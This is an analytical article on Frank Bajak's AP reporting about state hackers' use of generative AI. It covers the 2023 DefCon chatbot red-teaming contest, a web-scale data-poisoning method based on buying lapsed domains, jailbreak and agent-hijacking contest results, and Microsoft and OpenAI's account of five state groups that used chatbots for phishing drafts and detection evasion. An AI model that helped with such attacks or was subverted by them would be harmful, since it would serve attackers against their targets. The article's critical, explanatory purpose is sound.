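# Frank Bajak's reporting on AI-enabled hacking and state cyber threats

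## Frank Bajak's work at the AP and the state hacking he covered

Frank Bajak is a journalist who reported on technology and cybersecurity for the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency. In 2023 and 2024 he wrote about government hackers' first documented uses of generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or sound on request. His main story on the subject, in February 2024, covered accounts that Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had closed after tying them to hackers from Iran, North Korea, Russia and China.

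Bajak had been both a foreign correspondent and an editor, and the AP called him its first technology editor in an April 2020 obituary of a colleague (*Anick Jesdanun, longtime Associated Press technology writer, dies at 51*, Honolulu Star-Advertiser). In 2014 he was the agency's chief of Andean news, working from Lima, when Columbia University gave him a Maria Moors Cabot Prize for reporting on Latin America (*AP’s Frank Bajak among Cabot Prize winners*, Associated Press, 2014). At the ceremony he told fellow journalists that if they wanted people "to trust us with delicate data" they had to know how to protect it (*Cabot Prize goes to 6 journalists*, Associated Press). He was already covering hacking by then, and in September 2014 the Washington Examiner carried his story about hackers who had rattled Peru's cabinet.

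By 2021 he was regularly covering hacks, including the attack that crippled a large US fuel pipeline, in a story Fortune ran that May. His later stories carry the title "AP Technology Writer" and often a Boston dateline. His last bylined stories appeared in Fortune on May 23, 2024 and in Insurance Journal, a trade publication, on May 28. That suggests he left the AP around then or later, though neither outlet gives a date.

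The headlines on Bajak's AP stories, and occasionally words in the text, may not be his. Newspapers kept the AP in business from the mid-1800s on, according to Bauder and Lichtenberg's (2026) report on the agency's recent turn away from them. Papers and websites that subscribe to the AP write their own headlines for its stories, and some cut or alter the text. *Chinese hackers breached State Dept., other government email*, a July 2023 story by Bajak and Lee, names no individual victim in its headline. An apparently later AP version, *Chinese hackers breached State Dept., Raimondo’s email on eve of Blinken visit*, names Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The New York Sun's version, *Communist China Deflects Accusations of Hacking Emails of Commerce Secretary*, adds the word "Communist" before "Chinese hackers." The first version of a story may also be a single paragraph, as with Bajak's *Microsoft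 says state-backed Russian hackers accessed emails of senior leadership team members* from January 2024.

### The terms and the stories

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models ("models" for short), a kind of generative AI that companies train on vast amounts of text. The companies also add safeguards, which are further training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its flaws. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in the data an AI system learns from.

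State-backed hackers break into computers for a government, either as its employees or with its support. One way they get in is social engineering, which means deceiving people. The most common form is phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Spear-phishing is phishing aimed at a chosen person. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer. Assessing what AI adds to hacking requires estimating its uplift, meaning what it lets an attacker do beyond what the same person could do with other available tools.

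The fullest list of Bajak's work from these years is Fortune's *Frank Bajak*, an author page at a business magazine that reprinted him often. With its older entries, which Fortune takes back to November 2022, it has 30 stories up to May 2024. More than half are about break-ins, ransomware or their aftermath, and four are about generative AI. Counting one interview that Fortune does not list, these are the pieces that matter here:

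- May 2023: an interview with Josh Lospinoso, a former US Army cyber officer who had founded a security company.
- August 2023: a story on a contest to red-team chatbots at DefCon, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Fortune ran it on August 13 and Insurance Journal on August 15.
- February 14, 2024: the story on Microsoft, OpenAI and five state-backed groups.
- May 2024: a story on US intelligence agencies' own use of generative AI. Fortune ran it on May 23, three days after a related piece on Nand Mulchandani, who managed AI for the CIA.

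Bajak may have written a few more stories about AI in general. Quartz lists interviews about federal AI standards and with the Pentagon's AI chief, and a story on autonomous weapons. But the site seems to have merged his credits with those of Michael Liedtke, another AP technology writer, so it is hard to tell which of them wrote each piece.

No headline or summary on Fortune's or Insurance Journal's list of his stories is about criminals using AI. Fortune's list omits the Lospinoso interview, so it could also be missing a story on this subject, but he seems to have published very little on it. In those months he covered older kinds of cybercrime. Insurance Journal carried his reports on the mortgage lender loanDepot, where a cyberattack in January 2024 disrupted loan processing, and on Georgia's largest county, where hackers shut down office phone lines and threatened to release sensitive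 data.

### What state-backed hackers did without AI

Estimating how much AI helps hackers requires some idea of what they could do before they had chatbots, and Bajak's ordinary coverage of hacking is a reasonable source for that. People investigating a break-in can often tell which account or device the intruder came through. They are much less likely to learn whether the intruder asked a chatbot for help choosing the target or writing a script, because the company that runs the model holds the records of that conversation. So hackers may have used AI even when a story doesn't mention it, but the stories can still show how far ordinary methods went.

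The earliest of the cases is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed group that the company publicly described on May 24, 2023. Bajak (2023), in *China-backed hacker group called ‘Volt Typhoon’*, reported that the group had been active since mid-2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It targeted US critical infrastructure, including sites in Guam, where the United States has a major military presence. Its victims included organizations in utilities, shipping, communications and education. The hackers got in through internet-facing Fortinet FortiGuard devices, then took over routers and other small-office equipment so that their activity blended into normal network traffic.

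The story mentions machine learning, the broader family of techniques that includes generative AI, but not generative AI itself. Fortinet had designed the devices to use machine learning to detect malware. The experts were worried about the campaign's purpose. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's security firm Mandiant, told Bajak that such probing from China was rare, and that China had generally held back tools that could prepare disruptive attacks for a war. Fortune's editors went further than the reporting, writing in the headline that the group "has been working to cripple American infrastructure." Microsoft had said only that the hackers "could be laying the technical groundwork" for disruption in a future crisis.

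Seven weeks later Microsoft disclosed a theft of email from US officials who dealt with China, shortly after Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. *China government hackers worked for months to infiltrate Microsoft accounts* (2023), a story by Bajak and Matthew Lee that ran in Fortune, reported that about 25 organizations were affected. The hackers, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used forged authentication tokens, the data a service uses to confirm a user's identity. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, said it was unclear how they had forged the tokens. A White House spokesman credited the government's own defenses with catching the hackers. The reporters themselves added that these defenses amounted to a data-logging feature for which Microsoft charged extra. An official of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told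 them that some victims lacked the feature and had to learn of the breach from Microsoft. China's foreign ministry called the accusation disinformation.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2021 to examine major breaches, gave a fuller account. Bajak (2024) reported in *Microsoft committed a ‘cascade of errors’* that the board counted 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals among the victims. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board called the intrusion preventable and blamed "a cascade of avoidable errors" at Microsoft and a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. It also found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got in.

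Because of that gap in the account, nobody can rule out that AI helped somewhere, but neither the officials in July nor the board in April reported any sign of it. The group's history also suggests it didn't need AI. According to the board, Storm-0558 had been compromising cloud providers and stealing authentication keys since at least 2009, against companies including Google, Yahoo, Adobe and Morgan Stanley.

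The Iranian case was much cruder. On November 25, 2023, the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, a small utility in western Pennsylvania, discovered that hackers had broken into one of its industrial control devices. Bajak and Levy's *Breaches by Iran-affiliated hackers spanned multiple U.S. states, federal agencies say* reported on an advisory in which US and Israeli authorities blamed a group affiliated with Iran and said it had victims in several states. The device, a Unitronics controller, was in a pumping booster station, according to Quartz's copy of the story. The hackers left an electronic calling card on its screen. The authorities' explanation, which did not involve AI, was that the hackers picked the device because it was Israeli-made. The hackers therefore chose victims by their brand of equipment, which many small utilities might own. The authority's chairman, Matthew Mottes,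 said federal officials had told him of at least four other breaches by the same group, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The last case was an attack on Microsoft itself. In January 2024 the company announced that hackers from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been reading the email of senior executives and of its cybersecurity and legal staff since late November. The same team was behind the SolarWinds campaign, which had compromised US government departments and more than 100 companies and think tanks. This time the hackers used a simple method, which Bajak (2024) explained in *Russian hackers broke into Microsoft’s corporate email system*. In "password spraying," an attacker tries one common password on many accounts. The hackers got into an old test account this way and used its permissions to reach the executives' mail. The article mentions AI only once, in Microsoft's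 statement that it had no evidence of access to customer environments, source code "or AI systems."

Seven weeks later, on March 8, Microsoft contradicted part of that assurance. It said that the hackers had used what they stole to get into some source-code repositories and internal systems, and that it was still trying to evict them. The hackers had also taken passwords, certificates and authentication keys from emails between Microsoft and its customers. In *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained*, Bajak (2024) quoted Tom Kellermann of Contrast Security, who warned that the Russians could now attack Microsoft's customers through its products. Amit Yoran, head of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of "misleading statements." Again, nobody quoted in the story suggested that the hackers had used AI.

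The February 2024 story on AI came out between Microsoft's January announcement and its March admission. Microsoft was a main source for that story, as it had been for Volt Typhoon and the theft of officials' email. It has an unusually good view of state-backed hackers because so many of their targets run its software. But it also sells security products, and its record of candor in this period was poor. The review board found that in September 2023 the company published a likely root cause for the Chinese intrusion without having established one, and didn't correct the statement until the following March. Microsoft's findings about AI may still be right, but its commercial interest and poor record are reasons to look for support from other sources.

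Bajak's main work on criminal hackers in 2023 was about ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment, often with a threat to publish what they have copied. In *After school hacks, ransomware criminals expose kids' private files online*, Bajak, Hollingsworth and Fenn (2023) examined files that gangs had stolen from US schools and posted, including complete sexual assault case files among more than 300,000 documents from the Minneapolis school district. Posting stolen files does not require AI. The reporters concluded that the lasting damage was the exposure of students' and teachers' private records, more than the closures or the recovery costs.

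## The 2023 DefCon contest and the weakness of chatbot safeguards

A chatbot's safeguards should stop it from drafting phishing emails or malware for anyone who asks. Bajak's story of August 13, 2023 was largely about how weak those safeguards were. He wrote it during the three-day DefCon contest, in which 2,244 people, by the organizers' later count, tried to expose flaws in eight leading language models. An early version of the story put the number at 3,500. The text in Fortune credits only the AP, but the magazine lists the story under Bajak's name.

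The organizers did not plan to publish results until about February 2024, so Bajak had no findings to report. He relied on earlier research and on security experts, most of them critical of the industry.

Bajak's story describes two dangers, AI as a tool for attackers and AI as a target. His example of the first is an unnamed researcher who got ChatGPT to write phishing emails and a recipe for wiping out humanity. An example of the second is Tom Bonner of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, who tricked a Google system into labeling a piece of malware harmless. Spammers also beat Gmail's AI-powered detection four times between late 2017 and early 2018, years before ChatGPT. Most of the story's examples are about AI as a target, so they provide little evidence about whether chatbots make hackers more dangerous. The two dangers overlap when someone attacks a chatbot's safeguards to use it against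 other people.

### Was security an afterthought?

Bajak made the story's broadest claim, that "security was an afterthought" in the training of these models, without attributing it to anyone. He also called the models "too unwieldy, brittle and malleable," citing academic and corporate research in general. His closest support for the first claim is a 2021 report by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, quoted later in the story, which also used the word "afterthought." But the report covered AI systems of all kinds and was written before ChatGPT existed.

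The claim seems too sweeping as a description of the chatbots of 2023. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a report from the contest floor, most of the contestants interviewed described large differences between the models' safeguards. Nvidia's model had more protections than others, while at least one model had few or none, and "afterthought" fits a model like that much better than it fits Nvidia's.

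The experts Bajak quoted were about as harsh as he was. Bonner said, "There are no good guardrails." Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, mocked the idea that companies could secure finished systems by sprinkling "magic security dust" on them, patching them or bolting on protection. He criticized Microsoft on similar grounds six months later. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, compared the state of chatbot security to "computer security 30 years ago" and expected the contestants to find new, hard problems.

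Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, which had supplied one of the models, replied for the industry. He conceded to reporters that understanding the models' capabilities and safety problems was "sort of an open area of scientific inquiry." He told CyberScoop that Anthropic had a large team evaluating its models but could not red-team at scale on its own. His account is some evidence against the "afterthought" criticism for one company, though it comes from the company itself.

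Bajak also wrote that companies now barely disclose serious hacks of AI systems, and Bonner accused them of hiding problems. This may well be true, but it is hard to check because the evidence would be the hacks that companies have not disclosed.

### The $60 attack

Bajak's story cited a study co-written by Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Bajak reported that corrupting 0.01% "of a model" was enough to spoil it and could cost as little as $60, and that the researchers had bought expired web domains and "posted bad data on them." The paper supports the worry about data poisoning, but Bajak got several details wrong.

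In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten large image datasets. Such a dataset is often a list of web addresses with captions, so everyone who uses it has to download the images again. If a domain lapses, a buyer can put different images at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 of 408 million images. The percentage therefore refers to captioned images used as training data, rather than the text from which chatbots mainly learn.

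The researchers bought six domains for each dataset but posted nothing harmful on them. They returned an error message to every image request and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the damage separately, on their own copy of the data. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, choosing images whose domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. Then they trained an image-recognition model on the altered data. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model mislabel one chosen picture, and more than 90% of the time in getting a harmless picture flagged as indecent. Altering much less than 0.01% of the data could therefore cause chosen mistakes, but the researchers did not show that $60 would ruin a whole model.

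Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already used this attack, and found none in the two datasets they checked. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets have since adopted a check that would detect swapped images. The researchers described a comparable weakness in the copies of Wikipedia that developers use to train language models, and they notified Wikipedia.

For his other evidence on poisoning, Bajak cited a book by Hyrum Anderson and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who called the security of text and image models "pitiable." They had surveyed more than 80 organizations and found that the vast majority had no plan for responding to data poisoning or dataset theft. This evidence is not fully independent of the poisoning study, because Anderson is one of that paper's nine authors.

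Bajak's May 2023 interview with Josh Lospinoso gives a better sense of how common such attacks were. Lospinoso had spent more than a decade writing hacking tools for the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, and his company, Shift5, worked with the US military. In the version published as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, he named theft and data poisoning as the two main threats to AI systems. He said poisoning had occurred, but "we are not seeing it broadly." His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users sent it abusive messages until it produced inflammatory ones, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay was a much easier target than a dataset of hundreds of millions of images because anyone could talk to it.

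Lospinoso also pointed out that defenders had long used AI to filter out phishing emails and detect malware. Attackers used AI to try to get past those defenses. He saw a more basic problem than AI in the military's weapons systems. Many were decades old, had been retrofitted with digital technology, and were "profoundly vulnerable" even without AI.

### The intelligence agencies' worries

Both dangers came up again a year later in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). Bajak reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a generative AI tool that the CIA had built to work on unclassified and publicly or commercially available data. He was also the first to report that a contractor called Rhombus Power had used generative AI to write summaries of evidence for US agencies in a 2019 operation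 against Chinese fentanyl trafficking.

Bajak was less careful with another of the contractor's feats, stating as fact that Rhombus had used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. The story includes no independent support for this.

Bajak wrote that adversaries could steal or poison the agencies' AI models. The White House was concerned that someone might tamper with commercial models before the agencies adopted them, and Bajak added that research showed this to be "very much a threat." Research of the kind he had cited in the DefCon story shows that poisoning is feasible, but not that anyone had poisoned a model used by a government. John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, was concerned that developers could not guarantee that a trained model had forgotten a particular piece of information,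 such as an American's private data.

Bajak wrote that, in the near term, countering adversaries' use of AI could be more important than how US agencies used the technology. He listed piercing US defenses and spreading disinformation among the adversaries' aims. He presented this as his own judgment and quoted no official in support of it.

### What the contest found

The organizers published their full results on April 3, 2024, about two months later than Bajak had said they would. Reporters drew nearly opposite lessons. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) described the attackers as winning, while a Washington Post article reprinted by ITPro Today described the chatbots as "actually rather hard to trick into violating their own rules."

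Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. According to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, contestants held 17,469 conversations with the models. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading, when they thought they had completed a task, and the judges accepted 2,702. That is 15.5% of all conversations but about 42% of submissions. (The slides give 45% without explaining the difference.) Contestants averaged slightly more than one accepted submission each.

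The type of task mattered too. The Post's figures, which are shares of submissions, show that getting a model to make a mistake was much easier than getting it to endorse something abhorrent:

| Task | Successful submissions |
| --- | --- |
| Produce faulty math | 76% |
| Invent a place | 61% |
| Misstate the law | 45% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

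Contestants also succeeded in more than half of the submissions that tried to extract a hidden credit card number or gain administrator rights at a fictional company. These tasks come closest to ordinary hacking, with the AI as the target. But one well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts, which counts against Bonner's remark that there were no good guardrails. The approaches that worked best looked much like normal use, and the organizers concluded that this makes attacks hard to block.

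None of the 21 tasks specifically asked contestants to obtain a phishing email or malware. The closest tasks were getting instructions for secretly watching someone and getting bad security advice. Two others asked for any "harmful response," so some people may have tried for malware, but the published results do not report it separately. The contest therefore provides little evidence about chatbots helping people break into computers, the danger that matters most for Bajak's later reporting.

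The results also do not show how good any one company's safeguards were. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organizers' explanation that their data did not identify which company's model had produced which answer. The organizers also noted that some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. Employees of two participating companies, Google and Cohere, were among the report's authors. Sven Cattell, founder of the AI Village, which co-organized the contest, told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like."

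Cattell later called red-teaming "B.S.," arguing that no small team can foresee every use of a model (Goldman, 2025, *AI security risks are in the spotlight*). He wanted companies and outside researchers to report and fix flaws together, as they do for other software. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an attempt to do this at DefCon that year, where 495 hackers looked for flaws in a single open model.

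### Safeguards in 2025 and 2026

Safeguards have improved since then, but unevenly. The broadest evidence is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its experts found that every system they tested was vulnerable to a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to answer many different kinds of forbidden request. But the time an expert needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

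Those two tests concerned biological weapons, which companies guard against most heavily. AISI often found it much easier to get past safeguards on other subjects. Hacking may be inherently harder to guard against because many of the same requests have innocent purposes, such as testing a network's security. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

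These results fit poorly with McGraw's argument. AISI credited the improvement to better safety training, separate systems that monitor conversations, and faster repair of known weaknesses. Much of this is the kind of patches and add-ons he had dismissed. These measures have made attacks take more time and resources, but they have not stopped skilled attackers.

Tests in 2026 found the same unevenness in newer models:

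- AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.
- FAR.AI, a research group, measured what it would cost to make four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its July tests. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.
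- Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. In GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), they reported that their requests set off the safeguards of all four. They got around them anyway, using common techniques, and obtained workable plans for physical attacks.

The GAO did not test hacking, and it may have used older versions of Claude and ChatGPT than FAR.AI did, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that a chatbot's safeguards may be strong on one subject and weak on another.

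AI also remains vulnerable as a target, and more now depends on it. Companies have begun to use agents, AI systems that can read a person's email or run code on their own, and an attacker can try to hijack one by planting instructions in the material it reads. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents this way. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, they succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models, though some models were hijacked far more often than others. In a separate contest in 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan with AISI, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded. That is only 3.4%, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

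Hackers can also avoid the best-defended chatbots by running other models themselves. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run them. AISI found that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. The developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, or stop someone from using them by closing an account.

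## The February 2024 story on Microsoft, OpenAI and five state groups

On February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts used by five state-backed hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Fortune published Bajak's AP story on the announcement, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, that morning. Western officials had been warning since 2023 that hackers were abusing AI tools, but had given few specifics. Satter's Reuters story, *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran*, quotes Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, as saying this was "one of the first, if not the first" times an AI company had publicly discussed how hackers used its technology.

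Bajak's account of the hackers comes from two blog posts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) contains most of the detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) is shorter and refers readers to Microsoft's post for technical details. The two should count as roughly one source because the companies worked on the findings together and, as Bajak told his readers, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Neither post includes the hackers' conversations, so outsiders could not check the companies' descriptions of them.

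### What the hackers asked for

| Country | Bajak's name | Microsoft's name | Uses the companies described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea | Kimsuky | Emerald Sleet | Finding experts on North Korea, drafting phishing messages, understanding known software flaws, basic scripts |
| Iran | Revolutionary Guard | Crimson Sandstorm | Writing phishing emails, writing and fixing code, learning to evade detection |
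| Russia | Fancy Bear | Forest Blizzard | Research on satellites and radar, basic scripts |
| China | Aquatic Panda | Charcoal Typhoon | Research on companies and security tools, scripts, translation, messages to targets, commands for use after a break-in |
| China | Maverick Panda | Salmon Typhoon | Research on intelligence agencies and prominent people, translating technical papers, fixing code, learning to hide activity on a computer |

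Bajak mostly used other security researchers' names for the groups, though Microsoft claimed only that its groups overlap with those researchers' groups. Bajak also wrote that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had used the models, while Microsoft had described a group "assessed to be connected to" the Guard.

Four of the five groups used the models for research. The Russian group asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to the war in Ukraine. The North Korean group looked for think tanks and experts that focus on the country's defense and nuclear program. It was probably choosing targets, because Microsoft had already seen it pose as universities and charities to get such experts to share their views. It also asked about Follina, a publicly known flaw in a Windows support tool. Microsoft compared Maverick Panda's questions to ordinary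 use of a search engine.

Three groups wanted help with messages to targets. The most specific examples are from the Iranian group. One email was made to look like it came from an international development agency, and another was meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. Bajak quoted both and added that AI "helps accelerate and boost the email production." This is plausible, but neither company's post gives evidence of how quickly the emails were written or how many there were. Neither company reported that anyone had received one of these messages or fallen for it.

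All five groups asked for help with code, and much of it was mundane. The Russians wanted help handling files and searching text. The Iranians asked for code for apps and websites, but also for code that would run tasks when a user signed in or send information out of a computer by email. The last two kinds of code have innocent uses but would also be useful in malware.

The requests about evading detection were the closest to hacking. The Iranians tried to get code to evade detection and asked how to turn off antivirus software through Windows settings. Maverick Panda researched common ways to hide a running program. Aquatic Panda asked about advanced commands and deeper access to systems. Microsoft regarded these requests as typical of hackers who have already broken in.

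Bajak reported the Iranian interest in evasion but left out both Chinese examples, the question about Follina, and the only refusal Microsoft described, in which a model declined to help Maverick Panda with potentially malicious code. That refusal is some evidence that the safeguards worked, but they could have done little about most of the other requests. Requests to translate a technical paper or fix a script give no obvious grounds for refusal unless the company knows who is asking.

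### How the companies found and closed the accounts

Microsoft started with hackers it already knew. It was tracking more than 300 groups, including 160 that worked for states, by the digital identities and equipment they used in attacks. It wrote that it had collected activity from "known threat actor infrastructure" and shared it with OpenAI, so that OpenAI could look for abuse of its service. The match might have been as simple as a sign-in to ChatGPT from a server that Microsoft had seen in an earlier attack. Neither company disclosed what had matched or how confident it was in each case.

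OpenAI described its side of the work only in general terms, saying that its investigators use the company's own models to pursue leads, study how the hackers interact with the service and try to work out their broader intentions. It then terminated the accounts it had identified. Microsoft wrote that all accounts and "assets" associated with the five groups had been disabled, but did not explain what the assets were.

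The companies closed the accounts because of who the users were, regardless of what they had asked for. Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters that the company didn't want known hackers to have the technology, "independent of whether there's any violation of the law" or of its terms of service. Microsoft also promised to notify other AI companies when it saw hackers using their services. The ban did not extend to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, as Satter pointed out, so the hackers could still have used it to research many of the same questions.

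Neither Burt nor Rotsted would tell Reuters how many accounts the companies had suspended or how active those accounts had been. The users could therefore have been a few curious individuals or large teams that used ChatGPT every day.

Six days later, Bruce Schneier, whom Bajak had quoted on the DefCon contest, argued that the companies could have learned what the hackers were doing only if they were able to "spy on chatbot sessions" (Schneier, 2024). This seems partly right. Microsoft's account suggests that the search began with the hackers' equipment, but a person or a program must have examined the conversations to learn about the email to feminists. Some readers objected to the word "spy" because people expect cloud companies to monitor their services. *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, a later essay on Schneier on Security, treated that objection as a sign of how far expectations of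 privacy had shifted.

This way of finding hackers could miss many of them. A group that signed up with new identities and equipment might have escaped notice, and the more skilled groups are probably better at this. Microsoft called the five groups a "sample," chosen to illustrate techniques that defenders should track, so they do not show how many of the 160 state groups were using AI. The companies also could not see what hackers did with anyone else's models. OpenAI later reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that more and more of the hackers and propagandists it caught seemed to be using several models.

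Closing an account is a weak penalty because a banned user can try to open another. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse.

### Were these "offensive cyber operations"?

Microsoft's main caveat was that its research with OpenAI had not found "significant attacks employing the LLMs [large language models] we monitor closely." The companies had seen requests to a chatbot but did not connect any of them to a particular break-in. Burt told Reuters that the hackers were "just using this technology like any other user."

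All four full-length copies of Bajak's story considered here omit that caveat, and the copy in Fortune nearly reverses it. There Bajak wrote that, according to Microsoft, the "attacks" it detected all involved models the partners owned. In the corresponding passage, Microsoft had said that it found no significant "attacks". Bajak may have put the word in quotation marks because he doubted it, but readers would not have known that. He did report that the techniques were at an early stage and not especially novel, and he quoted OpenAI's view that GPT-4, its best model at the time, gave hackers little extra help. Anyone who read the whole story would have gotten a fairly accurate impression.

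The AP's headline said the four countries were using AI "in offensive cyber operations." This is defensible for the North Koreans and Iranians, because choosing a target and writing a convincing email are normal early steps in a break-in. It is harder to defend for the Russian questions about radar or the Chinese translation of technical papers, which look more like ordinary intelligence work.

Bajak also wrote that US rivals were using the models to breach networks more effectively and to "conduct influence operations." Neither post describes any of the five groups using AI in a breach or an influence operation.

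The claim that the culprits were "chiefly Iran and North Korea and to a lesser extent Russia and China" is also hard to trace, because neither post ranks the countries. The order fits Microsoft's descriptions, in which the Iranians and North Koreans used AI to support their usual work while the Russians and Chinese were mostly exploring. But Microsoft listed four kinds of use for each Chinese group and three for the Iranians. Without figures on volume, the ranking is only an impression, and it's unclear whether it was Microsoft's or Bajak's.

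Unlike Satter's Reuters story, Bajak's included no response from the accused governments. A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington told Satter that China opposed "groundless smears and accusations." Officials from the other three countries did not immediately reply. Satter also interviewed Burt and Rotsted, while Bajak quoted the companies only from written statements. Bajak did speak to outside critics, who do not appear in Satter's story.

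### The versions of the story

The openings of at least three full-length versions of the story differ in how much they claim. According to Fortune's copy, Microsoft had caught adversaries "using or attempting to exploit" generative AI "to mount or research offensive cyber operations." Slashdot's *Microsoft and OpenAI Say US Rivals Are Beginning To Use Generative AI* quoted the same words from the AP's own site that day, so Fortune's editors did not add them.

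The version on the website of KTVZ, an Oregon television station, is blunter. In *Microsoft says US rivals are beginning to use generative AI*, Bajak wrote that adversaries were starting to use Microsoft's AI "to mount or organize" operations. The third version appeared in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser and in Euronews' *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, China and Russia starting to use generative AI*. Its first sentence also has "mount or organize", but its second refers to threats that "used or attempted to exploit" the technology.

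"Mount or research" is the most accurate of these. Research was a large part of what the companies found, and "attempting" allows for requests that failed or that a model refused. "Organize" suggests that AI was helping to run the operations, and the posts offer no evidence of that.

The time stamps suggest that the more careful wording came first. Fortune's copy is marked 7:49 a.m. Eastern time. *Microsoft says US rivals are beginning to use generative AI* (2024), in Oregon's Bend Bulletin, has the "mount or organize" wording and is marked 12:59 p.m. This isn't conclusive, since a website can replace a story's text and keep the original time stamp.

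The versions also differ after OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 gave hackers only limited help. The next line in the KTVZ, Euronews and Honolulu copies, "Cybersecurity researchers expect that to change," is missing from Fortune's copy. The line names no researchers, though all four copies end with a forecast by Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, that AI would become a powerful weapon.

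Some readers saw only a one-paragraph version of the story. In the version on the website of KION, another television station, Bajak called the techniques "an emerging threat" and did not mention that Microsoft had found nothing especially new. A different version on the Local News 8 site, also under Bajak's byline, includes that qualification and the phrase "mount or research."

All the full-length copies contain a garbled passage about deepfakes and voice cloning, which calls something "a threat to democracy" in an election year and then ends on a comma. They seem to have been published in a hurry. Bajak was describing *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), a report Microsoft released the same day, but the broken sentence makes it unclear whether the election warning was Microsoft's or his own.

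### The charge that ChatGPT came out too soon

Bajak wrote that unnamed critics considered the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and later releases by Google and Meta, "irresponsibly hasty" because "security was largely an afterthought." It is unclear whether the claim about security was the critics' or his own. He had made nearly the same claim in his own voice six months earlier. Euronews attributed it to the critics in its subheading, writing that they "argue" security was an afterthought.

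The story next quotes Amit Yoran, the head of Tenable. "Of course bad actors are using large-language models," he said, adding that "that decision was made when Pandora's Box was opened." Yoran seems to have meant that misuse became inevitable once the public could use these models. The remark's position in the story makes it read as support for the charge of haste, but he did not say that waiting would have made the models safer. He also had a business interest in the subject, since Tenable had added generative AI to its security products the previous August (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

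In its post, OpenAI defended releasing models in general terms but did not answer these critics directly. It argued that "learning from real-world use (and misuse)" is a key part of making AI safer over time, and that watching the most sophisticated hackers gave it early warning of practices that might spread.

The five cases fit this argument reasonably well. The companies caught state-backed hackers who were still mostly experimenting, and learned something about what the hackers wanted. But the argument depends on a company being able to see how people use its model, which OpenAI could do with ChatGPT but Meta could not with the Llama models it let people download. In his sentence about hasty releases, Bajak treats both kinds of release alike, although releasing a downloadable model is much harder to undo.

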